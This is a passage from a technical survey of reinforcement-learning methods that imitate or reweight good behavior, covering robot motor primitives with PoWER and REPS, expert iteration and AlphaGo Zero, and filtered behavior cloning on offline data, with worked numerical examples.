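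In 2008 they also tested a real seven-joint Mitsubishi arm on an easier version of the problem, in which the controller sets joint velocities instead of torques. They had already trained the model that predicts the hand's motion, but the arm learned the controller while tracing the figure. The learned controller followed the figure about as well as the standard formula did.

These results show that the method can match a known solution, but Peters and Schaal did not compare it with other learning methods. The problem was also relatively easy in one respect, because each command got its own score immediately, whereas in many motor skills the score depends on a whole movement.

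### PoWER: varying the whole movement

Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, extended the approach to complete movements. The most direct way to do this is to add new noise to the command at every time step and weight each action by the reward collected from then on. But a physical arm's motors and links can't follow a command that jumps around, so much of the noise averages out and the rest strains the mechanics. The updates also become noisier as the number of time steps grows.

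Kober and Peters added the noise to the movement's parameters instead. They described each joint's motion with a *motor primitive*, which acts like a spring pulling the joint toward a goal, with an added push that varies over time. The push is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps, each active during one part of the movement, and it fades out at the end so the joint settles at its goal. The weights of the bumps are the parameters θ, and a small change to one of them gives a slightly different but still smooth movement.

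They called their algorithm PoWER, for Policy Learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns. In its simplest form, it draws a random offset ε for each parameter, keeps it for the whole trial, and records the return R. After several trials it moves the parameters by the return-weighted average of the offsets:

new θ = old θ + Σ Rᵢεᵢ ÷ Σ Rᵢ

If three trials change a parameter by −1, 0.5 and 2 and earn returns of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the parameter rises by 1.25, the average of the changes weighted by their returns. The full algorithm uses the return from each moment onward and accounts for how active each bump is at that moment.

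PoWER also reuses earlier trials, which saves time on the robot. It keeps only the best of them, roughly as many as there are parameters, because many poor trials with small weights could together bias the update. It therefore combines weighting with an elite set like the cross-entropy method's.

Kober and Peters compared five methods on simulated reaching tasks with one joint and ten parameters, averaging over 20 learning runs. PoWER learned fastest and found a slightly better movement than the three policy-gradient methods. The direct extension of reward-weighted regression came last. Because this extension shares PoWER's EM derivation, the weighting alone can't explain PoWER's success, and much of the difference must come from PoWER's smoother exploration and reuse of trials.

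PoWER also did best of the five methods at swinging up a heavy pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, both in simulation and on a real arm. The real-arm comparison is weaker evidence because it included only three learning runs per method.

### Ball-in-a-cup

In the best-known demonstration, Kober and Peters attached a children's toy to a seven-joint robot arm. The toy was a small cup with a ball hanging from it on a 40-centimeter string. The player has to jerk the cup so that the ball flies up, and then catch the ball in the cup.

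A person first guided the arm through the movement once by hand. The robot reproduced this three-second demonstration quite accurately, but the ball missed the cup by several centimeters. More demonstrations didn't help, because tiny differences in the cup's movement change where the ball goes.

The robot then practiced with PoWER, adjusting 31 parameters for each joint, or 217 in all. Two cameras tracked the ball. The reward was exp(−100d²), where d is the horizontal distance between the ball and the center of the cup as the ball falls past the level of the rim. If d is in meters, a perfect throw scores 1, a 5-centimeter miss scores 0.78, and a 20-centimeter miss scores 0.02. The distance was measured only on the ball's way down because the robot could otherwise have earned a high reward by hitting the cup from below.

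The ball first went into the cup after 42 to 45 trials. By about 75 trials the robot succeeded regularly, and after 100 it caught the ball every time. Kober and Peters averaged the learning curve over 20 runs. From their own experience, they estimated that nine-year-olds first succeed after about 35 attempts but never become as reliable as the robot. They added that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a robot can repeat a movement precisely, while children probably adapt better when the setup changes.

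They tried only PoWER on this task, so there are no scores for other methods, but they report that methods with independent noise at each step were too fragile for tasks like this on a real robot.

The demonstration made the problem much easier. With fewer than 31 parameters per joint, the robot's first attempt didn't lift the ball above the rim, so every trial scored zero and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. PoWER corrected an error of several centimeters in a movement that was already nearly right, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it could have discovered the throw without a demonstration. Practice on the real robot was still necessary, because none of the policies that Kober and Peters learned in a simulator worked on it without changes.

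### Limiting the size of each update

Setting the temperature remained a problem for methods with exponential weights. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) proposed choosing a limit on how far the policy may move and calculating the temperature from it.

Their method, known as REPS, looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose behavior stays within a Kullback-Leibler distance ε of the recorded data. (Another name for this distance is relative entropy.) For a single decision, the answer is

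new π(a) = old π(a) × exp(r(a)/η) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature η is the value that minimizes

g(η) = ηε + η log (average of exp(r/η) over the data)

With the rewards of 1, 1 and 8 from before, a limit of ε = 0.1 gives a temperature of about 7.8 and a new mean of 2.33. If every reward is ten times as large, the temperature rises to 78 and the mean is still 2.33. The user still has to choose ε, but that choice no longer depends on the units of the reward. Peters and colleagues warn that a very large ε can destroy the policy.

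In tasks with many steps, REPS replaces the reward in these formulas with an estimate of the action's advantage, which is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The values come from the same minimization, because REPS also requires the new policy's mix of states to be one the environment could produce. In Dambreville's coin-toss problem, where a lucky toss decided which runs were in the elite set, subtracting the state's value would remove the effect of the toss.

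Peters and colleagues tested REPS on three small problems designed to be hard for gradient methods. In one, the learner could take a reward of 2 at any time or pass up rewards for several steps to reach a state that gave 10 on every step. On average over 150 runs, REPS learned faster than two policy-gradient methods. They didn't test it against PoWER, because the version of REPS for whole trials appeared to be equivalent to PoWER.

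The results in a table-tennis simulation were more mixed. The robot had to learn which stroke from a library to use for each incoming ball, with a reward of 1 for a successful hit. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24 percent of the time, it improved to about 39 percent and then often got stuck. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59 percent. The limit applies to each update separately, so a series of small steps can still eliminate good strokes. *Reinforcement Learning by Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) also describes a real robot learning to return balls. Later researchers adapted exponential weighting by advantage to recorded data.

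### When the process reaches the best policy

A policy that never gets worse could still stop improving before it is optimal. In 2021, Štrupl and colleagues proved that an idealized version of reward-weighted regression, with plain returns as weights, does converge to the best possible policy. They assume that:

- all rewards are positive;
- the starting policy has *full support*, so that no action is out of reach from the start;
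- there is no *function approximation*, so the policy can take any form in each state independently, and the updates use exact expected returns;
- states and actions stay within bounded ranges, rewards and the environment's responses vary smoothly, and later rewards are discounted.

Under these conditions, the value of every state rises to the highest any policy can achieve, and the policy's probability concentrates on the best actions.

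In the proof, the values level off because they never fall and can't exceed a fixed maximum. Each round multiplies the ratio of a worse action's probability to a better one's by the ratio of their expected returns. Once the values have nearly leveled off, that factor stays below 1, so the worse action's probability shrinks toward zero. The final policy therefore chooses only the actions that are best by its own values, and any policy with that property is optimal.

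As a check, Štrupl and colleagues ran the update on a small four-room maze. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave 0.001, which kept the rewards positive. Across 100 random starting policies, average performance rose smoothly to the optimum. The program could calculate the expected returns almost exactly because it had the rules of the maze.

A robot has to estimate its returns from a few trials, and its policy is limited to certain forms. PoWER's policy is a bell curve around one movement. Suppose swinging the cup to the left or right would catch the ball but swinging it straight up would not. If the bell curve is centered on the straight swing, the successes on the two sides average out to the straight swing again. Dayan and Hinton's guarantee still holds, since the average reward doesn't fall, but the policy stays centered on a movement that fails. Štrupl and colleagues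 expect that with function approximation, the method can at best converge to a local optimum.

Full support is also of limited help on a robot. A bell curve gives every movement some probability, but a hundred trials will sample only movements close to the center. The theorem doesn't cover exponential transformations of the reward or the reuse of old trials, both of which the roboticists used. Kober and Peters relied instead on a good starting point, and they advise choosing one from which the robot can reach the desired movement without getting stuck in a local optimum.

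## Expert iteration: imitating tree search in Hex and Go

The robot arm learned from whichever movements its random noise produced. A program with a simulator can instead return to the same state repeatedly, try each action there, and compare the results before choosing what to imitate. Expert iteration repeats this process, using the network that imitates the search to make the next search stronger. A simpler version of the method appeared in 2003 in work on control and planning.

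### Policy iteration by classification

The textbook method of *policy iteration* alternates between two steps. The program first estimates Q(s, a), the average return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterward. It then builds a new policy that takes the action with the highest Q in each state. With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and repeating the steps leads to the best possible policy. But most interesting problems have too many states to go through one by one.

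Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, got around this by treating the choice of action as a classification problem. Their program samples a set of states. In each one, it tries every available action in many simulations, following the current policy from there to the end. It averages the returns from these simulations, called *rollouts*, and labels the state with the action that has the highest average. A classifier trained to predict these labels becomes the next policy.

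In the earlier problem, where actions A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the program would label C as the best action in the first round, given enough rollouts. It would do so even if the current policy never chose C, because the program tries every action. This loop can therefore add actions to the policy's support.

A short companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, reports two experiments. Starting from a random policy, the program learned to balance a pendulum in one or two rounds, using about 200 states. Riding a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometer away took about 5,000 states when the program drew them evenly from all possible ones. When it drew them from runs of the improved policy, 1,000 were enough. (The classifier hadn't learned that policy yet, so the program produced these runs by using rollouts to choose every action.)

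Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, describe a similar method for planning problems such as moving blocks into a required arrangement. They had begun developing it at about the same time. Their program keeps the estimated return of every action, not just which action is best. The learner can then tolerate errors in states where the choice hardly affects the return and concentrate on states where a wrong choice greatly reduces it.

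When the best action is only slightly better than the runner-up, a reliable label takes many rollouts. In the bound that Fern and colleagues prove, halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Rollouts also can't help if the current policy never earns a reward. In a large blocks problem, a random policy practically never reaches the goal, so every action looks equally bad. Fern and colleagues therefore began with easy problems. Their program made a few random moves from a starting arrangement, took part of the result as the goal, and increased the number of moves as the policy improved. The system came second of three in its track of a 2004 planning competition, against programs hand-written for each type of problem.

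A later method in this family was the first reinforcement-learning method to do well at Tetris, according to *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That method produced the player that averaged 51 million lines.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A rollout tests only the first action, because every later action follows the current policy and repeats its mistakes. *Monte Carlo tree search* improves the later moves as well. It uses thousands of simulated games to build a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. Each simulation starts at the root and follows the most promising branches until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds that position, estimates who is winning there (for example, by finishing the game with random moves), and updates the record of every branch it passed through. It runs more simulations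 through moves with good records, so it examines those moves and the opponent's best replies more closely. At the end, it plays the move with the most visits.

To decide which branch is most promising, the program has to balance good results against lack of testing. A common rule picks the move a in position s with the highest

r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c × √(log n(s) / n(s, a))

Here n(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and r(s, a) is the total reward from those tries. The first part is the move's average result, and the second is a bonus that is larger for moves with fewer tries. Suppose c is 0.25, one move has won 50 of 100 simulations, and the only other move has won 4 of 10. Their scores are 0.554 and 0.571, so the next simulation tries the second move despite its lower average. If it loses, its score falls to 0.527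 and the search goes back to the first.

### Expert iteration in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, White tries to connect the left and right edges, and one of them always succeeds. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration on a 9-by-9 board. They call the tree search the *expert* and the neural network the *apprentice*. Their loop works as follows:

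1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from them.
2. The expert searches each position and records what it found.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's findings.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search, which makes a stronger expert, and the loop starts again.

The search can find strong moves that the apprentice would not find on its own, but it needs 10,000 simulations for each position. The apprentice selects a move almost instantly and can generalize to positions that the search never examined.

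Anthony and colleagues first tested the imitation step separately, with a plain tree search as the expert. They ran it on 100,000 positions, each from a different game so that the positions would not resemble one another. Then they compared two targets for the apprentice. One was the move a* that the search finally chose, with the loss −log π(a* | s). The other was the share of simulations that went to each move:

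loss = −Σ [n(s, a)/n(s)] × log π(a | s)

If a search visits one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times, the chosen-move target labels the second move wrong, while the visit counts show that the two are about equally good.

Both apprentices failed to predict the expert's move about 47 percent of the time, but the one trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. (Elo is a rating scale from chess. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of games, and a lead of 200 about 75 percent.) Its errors evidently did less harm to its play. Fern and colleagues had the same aim when they kept the estimates for every action.

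Training on another 300,000 positions from the apprentice's own games added 120 points. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the expert it had imitated. That is too close to half to show which is better, but the network evaluates each position only once, while the expert runs 10,000 simulations.

Next, Anthony and colleagues put the apprentice into the search by adding a bonus to each move's score:

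100 × π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

A move to which the apprentice gives a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, far more than any average result, which can't exceed 1. The bonus falls to 0.5 after 99 visits and to 0.05 after 999. The network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but the simulation results can later outweigh the bonus. The guided search won 97 percent of games against the plain one. Running the network halves the speed of the search, but this matters little, because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gives it a win rate of only 56 percent.

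The researchers then compared expert iteration with the version of REINFORCE that DeepMind had used for the original AlphaGo. Both methods started from the best network so far. Averaged over five runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations. This count excludes the search's random playouts, which don't use the network. Expert iteration also improved in every round and varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the apprentice from learning only to beat its current opponent. Adding new positions in small batches to a growing dataset worked much better than generating a new dataset of 243,000 positions for each of three rounds.

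In a longer run, they gave the network a second output that estimated the chance of winning. They trained this output on games the apprentice finished alone, because finishing them with the expert would have taken too long. The search combined the estimate with the results of its random playouts. With equal training time, the version with value estimates became clearly stronger than the one without. Later apprentices could also beat experts from earlier in training without using search.

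The final test was against MoHex, a program that uses a hand-built theorem prover to rule out bad moves. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. With 10,000 simulations per move, the trained expert won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0 when MoHex also had 10,000, and 59.3 percent when MoHex had 100,000. It won 55.6 percent when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the expert's searches took.

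However, MoHex 1.0 was only the newest publicly available version. MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11-by-11 board, though the gap is probably slightly smaller on 9-by-9. A 75.3 percent win rate against MoHex 1.0 corresponds to a lead of about 194 points, so MoHex 2.0 might well have won.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go. Its paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), was already under review when Anthony and colleagues first published theirs. DeepMind named the program AlphaGo Zero because it started from random play and was given only the rules. The original AlphaGo had first learned from human games and then improved through a policy gradient.

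AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result for the player to move. The search has no random playouts. When it reaches a new position, it takes v as the estimate of who is winning. It follows the branch with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × p(a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average forecast from the positions beyond that move and N is the number of visits to the move.

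Every position in a game then supplies two training targets. The policy target π gives each move its share of the search's visits. The value target z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. The second trains the network to imitate the search, which is behavior cloning. The last term, weighted by a small constant k, keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorize its games.

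In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, using 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. To keep the games varied, the program chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each option. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of each search so that the search might try any move. A new network could generate training games only after it played 400 games against the best network so far and won more than 55 percent of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in forty. Anthony and colleagues did not use such a test because it would have required too much computation for them. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero's training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

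After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated several programs at five seconds per move:

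| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Imitation alone had brought the network, playing without search, from random play almost to the level of AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. Adding search raised its rating by another 2,130 Elo points. Part of that gain came from giving the program more than ten times as long per move in the rating games as in training, so the search that the network learned to imitate was weaker than the program rated at 5,185.

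### Learning from a lost game

A program that selected games by their outcome would imitate the winner's moves and ignore the loser's. Suppose that in some position one move wins 52 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and the policy plays each half the time. Training on won games raises the probability of the better move only to 0.5 × 0.52/0.51, or about 0.51. Even that assumes a very large sample, because distinguishing a two-point difference from luck takes roughly 5,000 games with each move.

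Search compares the two moves in the position itself, so its policy target doesn't depend on who won in the end. If a player makes 80 good moves and then loses through a blunder, the targets for the good moves are as useful as before. The blunder can be useful too. In the Hex experiments the apprentice played the games and the search analyzed the positions afterward, so a position where the apprentice went wrong could come with a better move as its label. In AlphaGo Zero the loss still matters for the value target. It lowers the forecasts for the loser's positions, and later searches then avoid them. (Papers on language models often use the name "expert iteration" for loops that only keep correct answers and involve no search.)

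This kind of learning needs a simulator, because the search has to explore moves without playing them. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, instead searches in a model it learns from experience.

The search also needs a reasonable estimate of who is winning at the positions where it stops, since a bad estimate can make the program play worse than it would without search. In a 13-by-13 Hex example from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the value estimate measured only how many more stones a player needed to complete a connection, so it rated central and edge cells the same when they were on equally short paths. Without search, the program used a policy with a built-in preference for the center. In one run, a search with 100 simulations won 11.5 percent of games against that policy, and one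 with 200 won 25 percent. With 800 simulations, the search looked far enough ahead to find forks and won 59 percent, and with 1,600 it won every game.

AlphaGo Zero's value estimates were also uninformative at first, since its network started with random parameters. But every finished game has a definite result, so the value target contained information from the first round.

### The optimization behind the visit counts

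The designers of AlphaGo's search rule tuned it by hand, and it isn't obvious why its visit counts should make a good training target. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the counts approximate the solution to a precise problem. It is to find the policy y that maximizes

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × D(π, y), with λ = c√N / (N + number of actions)

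Here π is the network's policy, q(a) is the search's estimate of each move's value, N is the number of simulations, and D is the Kullback-Leibler distance. The first part favors moves with high values, and the second penalizes moving away from the network's policy. The solution is

y(a) = λ π(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Swapping π and y inside D gives a solution proportional to π(a) × exp(q(a)/λ), which is the update from Relative Entropy Policy Search with λ as the temperature. The robots and the Go program were therefore making closely related updates. The Go program had a better source of values, and its temperature fell automatically as the search got longer.

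For the three actions A, B and C, with c = 1 and exact value estimates, the formula gives these targets:

| Target for the next policy | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Successful attempts only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Search with 5 simulations | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Search with 50 simulations | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
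| Search with 1,600 simulations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Visit counts come close to these figures only in a long search. Five visits can give a move a share of 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.68, and a good move found late in the search gets few visits. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with the exact solution and tested the change on a small version of MuZero. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions, the new version did far better with 5 simulations per step, mainly because its training target was better. From about 24 simulations upward, the two versions did about equally well.

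### When too little search makes the policy worse

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, found a more serious problem with short searches, which is that imitating them can make a network worse. Suppose a network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third earns a reward, of 1. Playing from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. If the program instead searches the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it never considers the third, and its average reward falls to 0.

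AlphaGo Zero's random noise gives unlikely moves a chance, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it can even spoil a policy that was already optimal. Danihelka and colleagues found a way to randomize the search that does come with a guarantee. For each move, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and adds it to log π(a). The move with the highest total then comes up exactly as often as it would in a draw from π. The program searches the n moves with the highest totals and plays the one with the highest

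g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. The move that the policy would have drawn is always among the n. Another move can overtake it only by having a higher value, so the final choice is never worse if the values are correct. In the example, a two-move search now includes the third move 49 percent of the time. If σ is steep enough for the values to decide, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

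The new training target also assigns the policy's estimated average value to moves that the search skipped. Training then raises the probability of searched moves that are better than average and lowers that of worse ones, while the skipped moves' probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another. In the cross-entropy method, by contrast, the probability of an option that misses the elite set can drop immediately to zero.

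Danihelka and colleagues found that the original MuZero failed to learn 9-by-9 Go with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while their repaired version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the repaired programs did at least as well as the originals on full-size Go and chess, so the changes matter mostly when computation is scarce.

### Learning without a tree

Two papers from 2026 suggest that some games don't need tree search in training. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network that only estimates values. The program looks one move ahead in every position and uses the value of the best position it can reach as the training target. It plays the best move most of the time and a random one otherwise. They compared this method with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero, on Connect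 Four and 7-by-7 Hex, where solvers can compute the true value of a position.

The simpler method learned more accurate values from the same number of training positions, possibly because AlphaZero's value target is the result of the whole game, which also reflects every later mistake. With one-move lookahead, the simpler method was competitive with AlphaZero's full search while using much less computation.

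Search still helped during play. When Boige and colleagues put their learned values into the search of an existing AlphaZero-style program for Othello and 9-by-9 Go, the program played better than it did with its own values and the same number of simulations. But these games are much smaller than full-size Go, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the one-move lookahead. Their network estimates the value Q(a) of every move directly, and the policy learns to imitate a target proportional to

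exp[(Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β)]

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and a larger α spreads probability over more moves. On five board games, including 9-by-9 Go and 11-by-11 Hex, this method trained up to four times as efficiently as existing ones. The two constants can't both be zero. In Matching Pennies, a simple two-player guessing game, the policies converged when α and β were large enough but kept cycling at smaller values.

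## Filtered behavior cloning: learning from the better part of recorded data

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded runs, with no new attempts. A hospital, for example, can't rerun last year's treatments to see what a different dose would have done, whereas a Go program can always play another game. The records may come from people, older control software or a half-trained policy, and they usually mix good runs with bad ones. A learning program can select which records to imitate, but it can't test its selections until it has finished learning.

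### Why value learning goes wrong on recorded data

Q-learning and related methods train their estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount for delay, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. But a′ may never appear in the records. Suppose the data contain two actions in s′, worth 5 and 6, and the network estimates that a third, untried action is worth 9 when it is really worth 1. The policy chooses the third action, the target for the previous state includes the 9, and the error spreads back to earlier states. A program that could make new attempts would soon try the third action, receive 1 and correct its estimate. With fixed records, nothing corrects the error, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high.

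*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) tested a conventional method of this kind on recorded data from simulated control tasks. The method did far worse than plain behavior cloning at making a humanoid run, scoring 1 against 382, but did better at swinging up a pole attached to a cart, scoring 855 against 386.

Behavior cloning trains the policy only on recorded actions, so it doesn't require estimating the value of untried ones. But cloning all the data copies the bad runs along with the good, so it helps to filter the data first.

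### Keeping the best runs

The simplest filter ranks the recorded runs by return and clones the best. In the formula for the loop, each recorded action gets the weight

w = 1 if its run is among the top X percent by return, otherwise 0

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, called this *percentile behavior cloning*. They used it to test whether their model, also called Decision Transformer, was in effect imitating the best runs in the data. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and it trains on all the data, with the outcome added to each example. It reads a sequence of states, actions and returns still to come, and learns to predict each action. To use it, one sets a high target return and subtracts each reward from it as the model acts.

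Their main tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert policy gets 100. The "medium" data come from one policy about a third as good as the expert. The "medium-replay" data contain everything a program recorded while training up to that level, including its clumsy early attempts. Averaging the published scores over four robots gives:

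| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Medium-replay | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 | 51.0 |

On the medium-replay data, keeping only the top 10 percent of runs almost tripled the score. On the medium data it made hardly any difference, presumably because runs from a single policy vary less in quality. Over all eight data sets, this filter, which takes a few lines of code, averaged 56.7. That roughly matched Decision Transformer, for which the paper reports an average of 56.1, although the eight scores it lists average 54.9. Conservative Q-learning, a leading value method that lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, averaged only 43.5.

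On Atari video games, the same filter lowered scores. Cloning all the data beat every filtered version in all four games tested. In Breakout, on a scale where 100 is the level of a professional player, cloning all the data scored 139, the top 40 percent 108, the top 25 percent 74 and the top 10 percent 29. Decision Transformer scored 268. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the filter's poor results to the small amount of data, 500,000 steps, or 1 percent of what the original program had recorded. But the medium-replay sets were even smaller, at 25,000 to 400,000 steps. The difficulty of the input probably matters too, since a walking robot's state is a list of 11 or 17 numbers and an Atari state is a set of screen images.

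Filtering works best when only the final outcome shows which actions mattered. In the game Key-to-Door, the player must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in the third. The player is rewarded only for reaching the door with the key. Random play succeeds 3.1 percent of the time, so 1,000 random runs contain about 31 successes. A policy cloned from only the successful runs succeeded 69.9 percent of the time, close to Decision Transformer's 71.8 percent. Conservative Q-learning, which has to pass the value of the door back through every intervening step, reached 13.1 percent.

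The best X in these comparisons was 10 in one setting and 100 in another, and finding it required trying the resulting policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Chen, Lu and colleagues therefore say percentile cloning is not a realistic method on its own.

### Judging each action against its state

A finer filter compares the return after an action with what was possible from that state. Mannor and colleagues did this in their maze with a separate threshold for each square. Setting a threshold for each state requires many visits to the same state, which robots almost never make.

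Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *BAIL*, replaced the separate thresholds with a smooth curve. Their method, Best-Action Imitation Learning, first computes G, the discounted return from each recorded step to the end of its run. It then fits a network V(s) that lies just above these returns, by minimizing

Σ (V(sᵢ) − Gᵢ)², subject to V(sᵢ) ≥ Gᵢ for every recorded step

They call this the *upper envelope* of the data. In practice, the method allows small violations but penalizes them 1,000 times as heavily as errors in the other direction. The final step is to clone the actions that pass the test

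w = 1 if G > x × V(s), otherwise 0

with x set so that a quarter of the data passes.

Suppose the recorded returns are 90 and 60 from an easy state, and 30, 28 and 10 from a hard state. A single threshold high enough to reject the 60 would also reject everything from the hard state. If the envelope passes through 90 and 30, then x = 0.8 keeps the 90, the 30 and the 28.

The envelope needs the right amount of smoothing. If it is too flexible, it passes through every recorded return, and every action looks like the best one available. If it is too stiff, it becomes a flat line at the highest return in the data, which is a single threshold again.

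Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on 22 data sets from simulated robots. BAIL had the highest average score on 18 of them and came within 5 percent of the best on two more. It also trained 30 to 50 times faster than the two value-based methods. The design assumes that the environment is deterministic, as it is in these simulators. If outcomes were partly random, lucky returns would raise the envelope.

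*Self-imitation learning* applies a similar idea to a program that is still making new attempts. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, had the program store its past runs and train on them with the weight

w = max(R − V(s), 0)

where R is the return that followed the action and V(s) is the program's current estimate for the state. If V(s) is 5, an action followed by a return of 8 gets a weight of 3, and one followed by 2 gets no weight. This combines selection and weighting. The justification is that in a deterministic environment, a return achieved once is achievable again. A return above the estimate therefore proves that the estimate was too low, while a return below it proves nothing about what was possible.

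The program alternates this step with ordinary policy-gradient training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a key to open a door. With policy-gradient training alone, the program sometimes picked up the key but didn't learn to do so reliably. When self-imitation was added, it quickly learned to repeat the successful attempts and could then explore while holding the key. Oh and colleagues note that self-imitation can backfire if a small nearby reward keeps drawing the program away from a larger one further on.

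### Weighting by advantage

Instead of rejecting actions below a threshold, one can give every recorded action a weight that rises with its advantage:

w = exp((R − V(s)) / T)

The temperature T works as in reward-weighted regression, the ancestor of these methods. In *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) used this formula in a method called MARWIL, with the advantages divided by their average size. They proved that if the advantages are exact, the policy defined by these weights is at least as good in every state as the one that produced the data. The proof also works for any other rule that raises the probabilities of better-than-average actions and lowers the others.

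In a car-racing simulator, plain cloning scored 2,710. The score rose to 9,492 as the researchers made the weights steeper by raising 1/T from 0 to 1. But in the comparison by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, MARWIL beat plain cloning on only 13 of the 22 data sets, mostly by small margins.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same weights in a loop that collects new runs, keeps the old ones, and trains on all of them. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the method's improvement over reward-weighted regression to subtracting V(s). Suppose the returns in one state are 100 and 101, and in another 0 and 1. With T = 1 and no subtraction, the first state's examples would weigh e¹⁰⁰ times as much as the second's. A table with a separate row for each state wouldn't be affected, but a network that has to fit both states at once would learn almost nothing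 about the second. After the subtraction, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 in both states. Peng and colleagues also capped the weights, because a few very large ones could disrupt training.

R is the result of one run, so these weights can still favor lucky actions over good ones. Wang, Novikov and colleagues therefore replaced R with a learned estimate of the action's average return. Their method, *critic-regularized regression*, trains a value network, the critic, alongside the policy and computes

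A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over a few actions a′ drawn from the policy

It then clones recorded actions, using either of two filters:

- zero-or-one: w = 1 if A(s, a) > 0, otherwise 0
- exponential: w = exp(A(s, a) / T)

The critic could still overestimate the value of untried actions, but the policy learns to copy recorded ones, so it rarely chooses actions far from the data for the critic to evaluate. On the humanoid task, the exponential version scored 586, the zero-or-one version 412, and the conventional value method 1. On the cart and pole, the zero-or-one version scored higher than the exponential version, 860 against 664.

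### Joining the good halves of two runs

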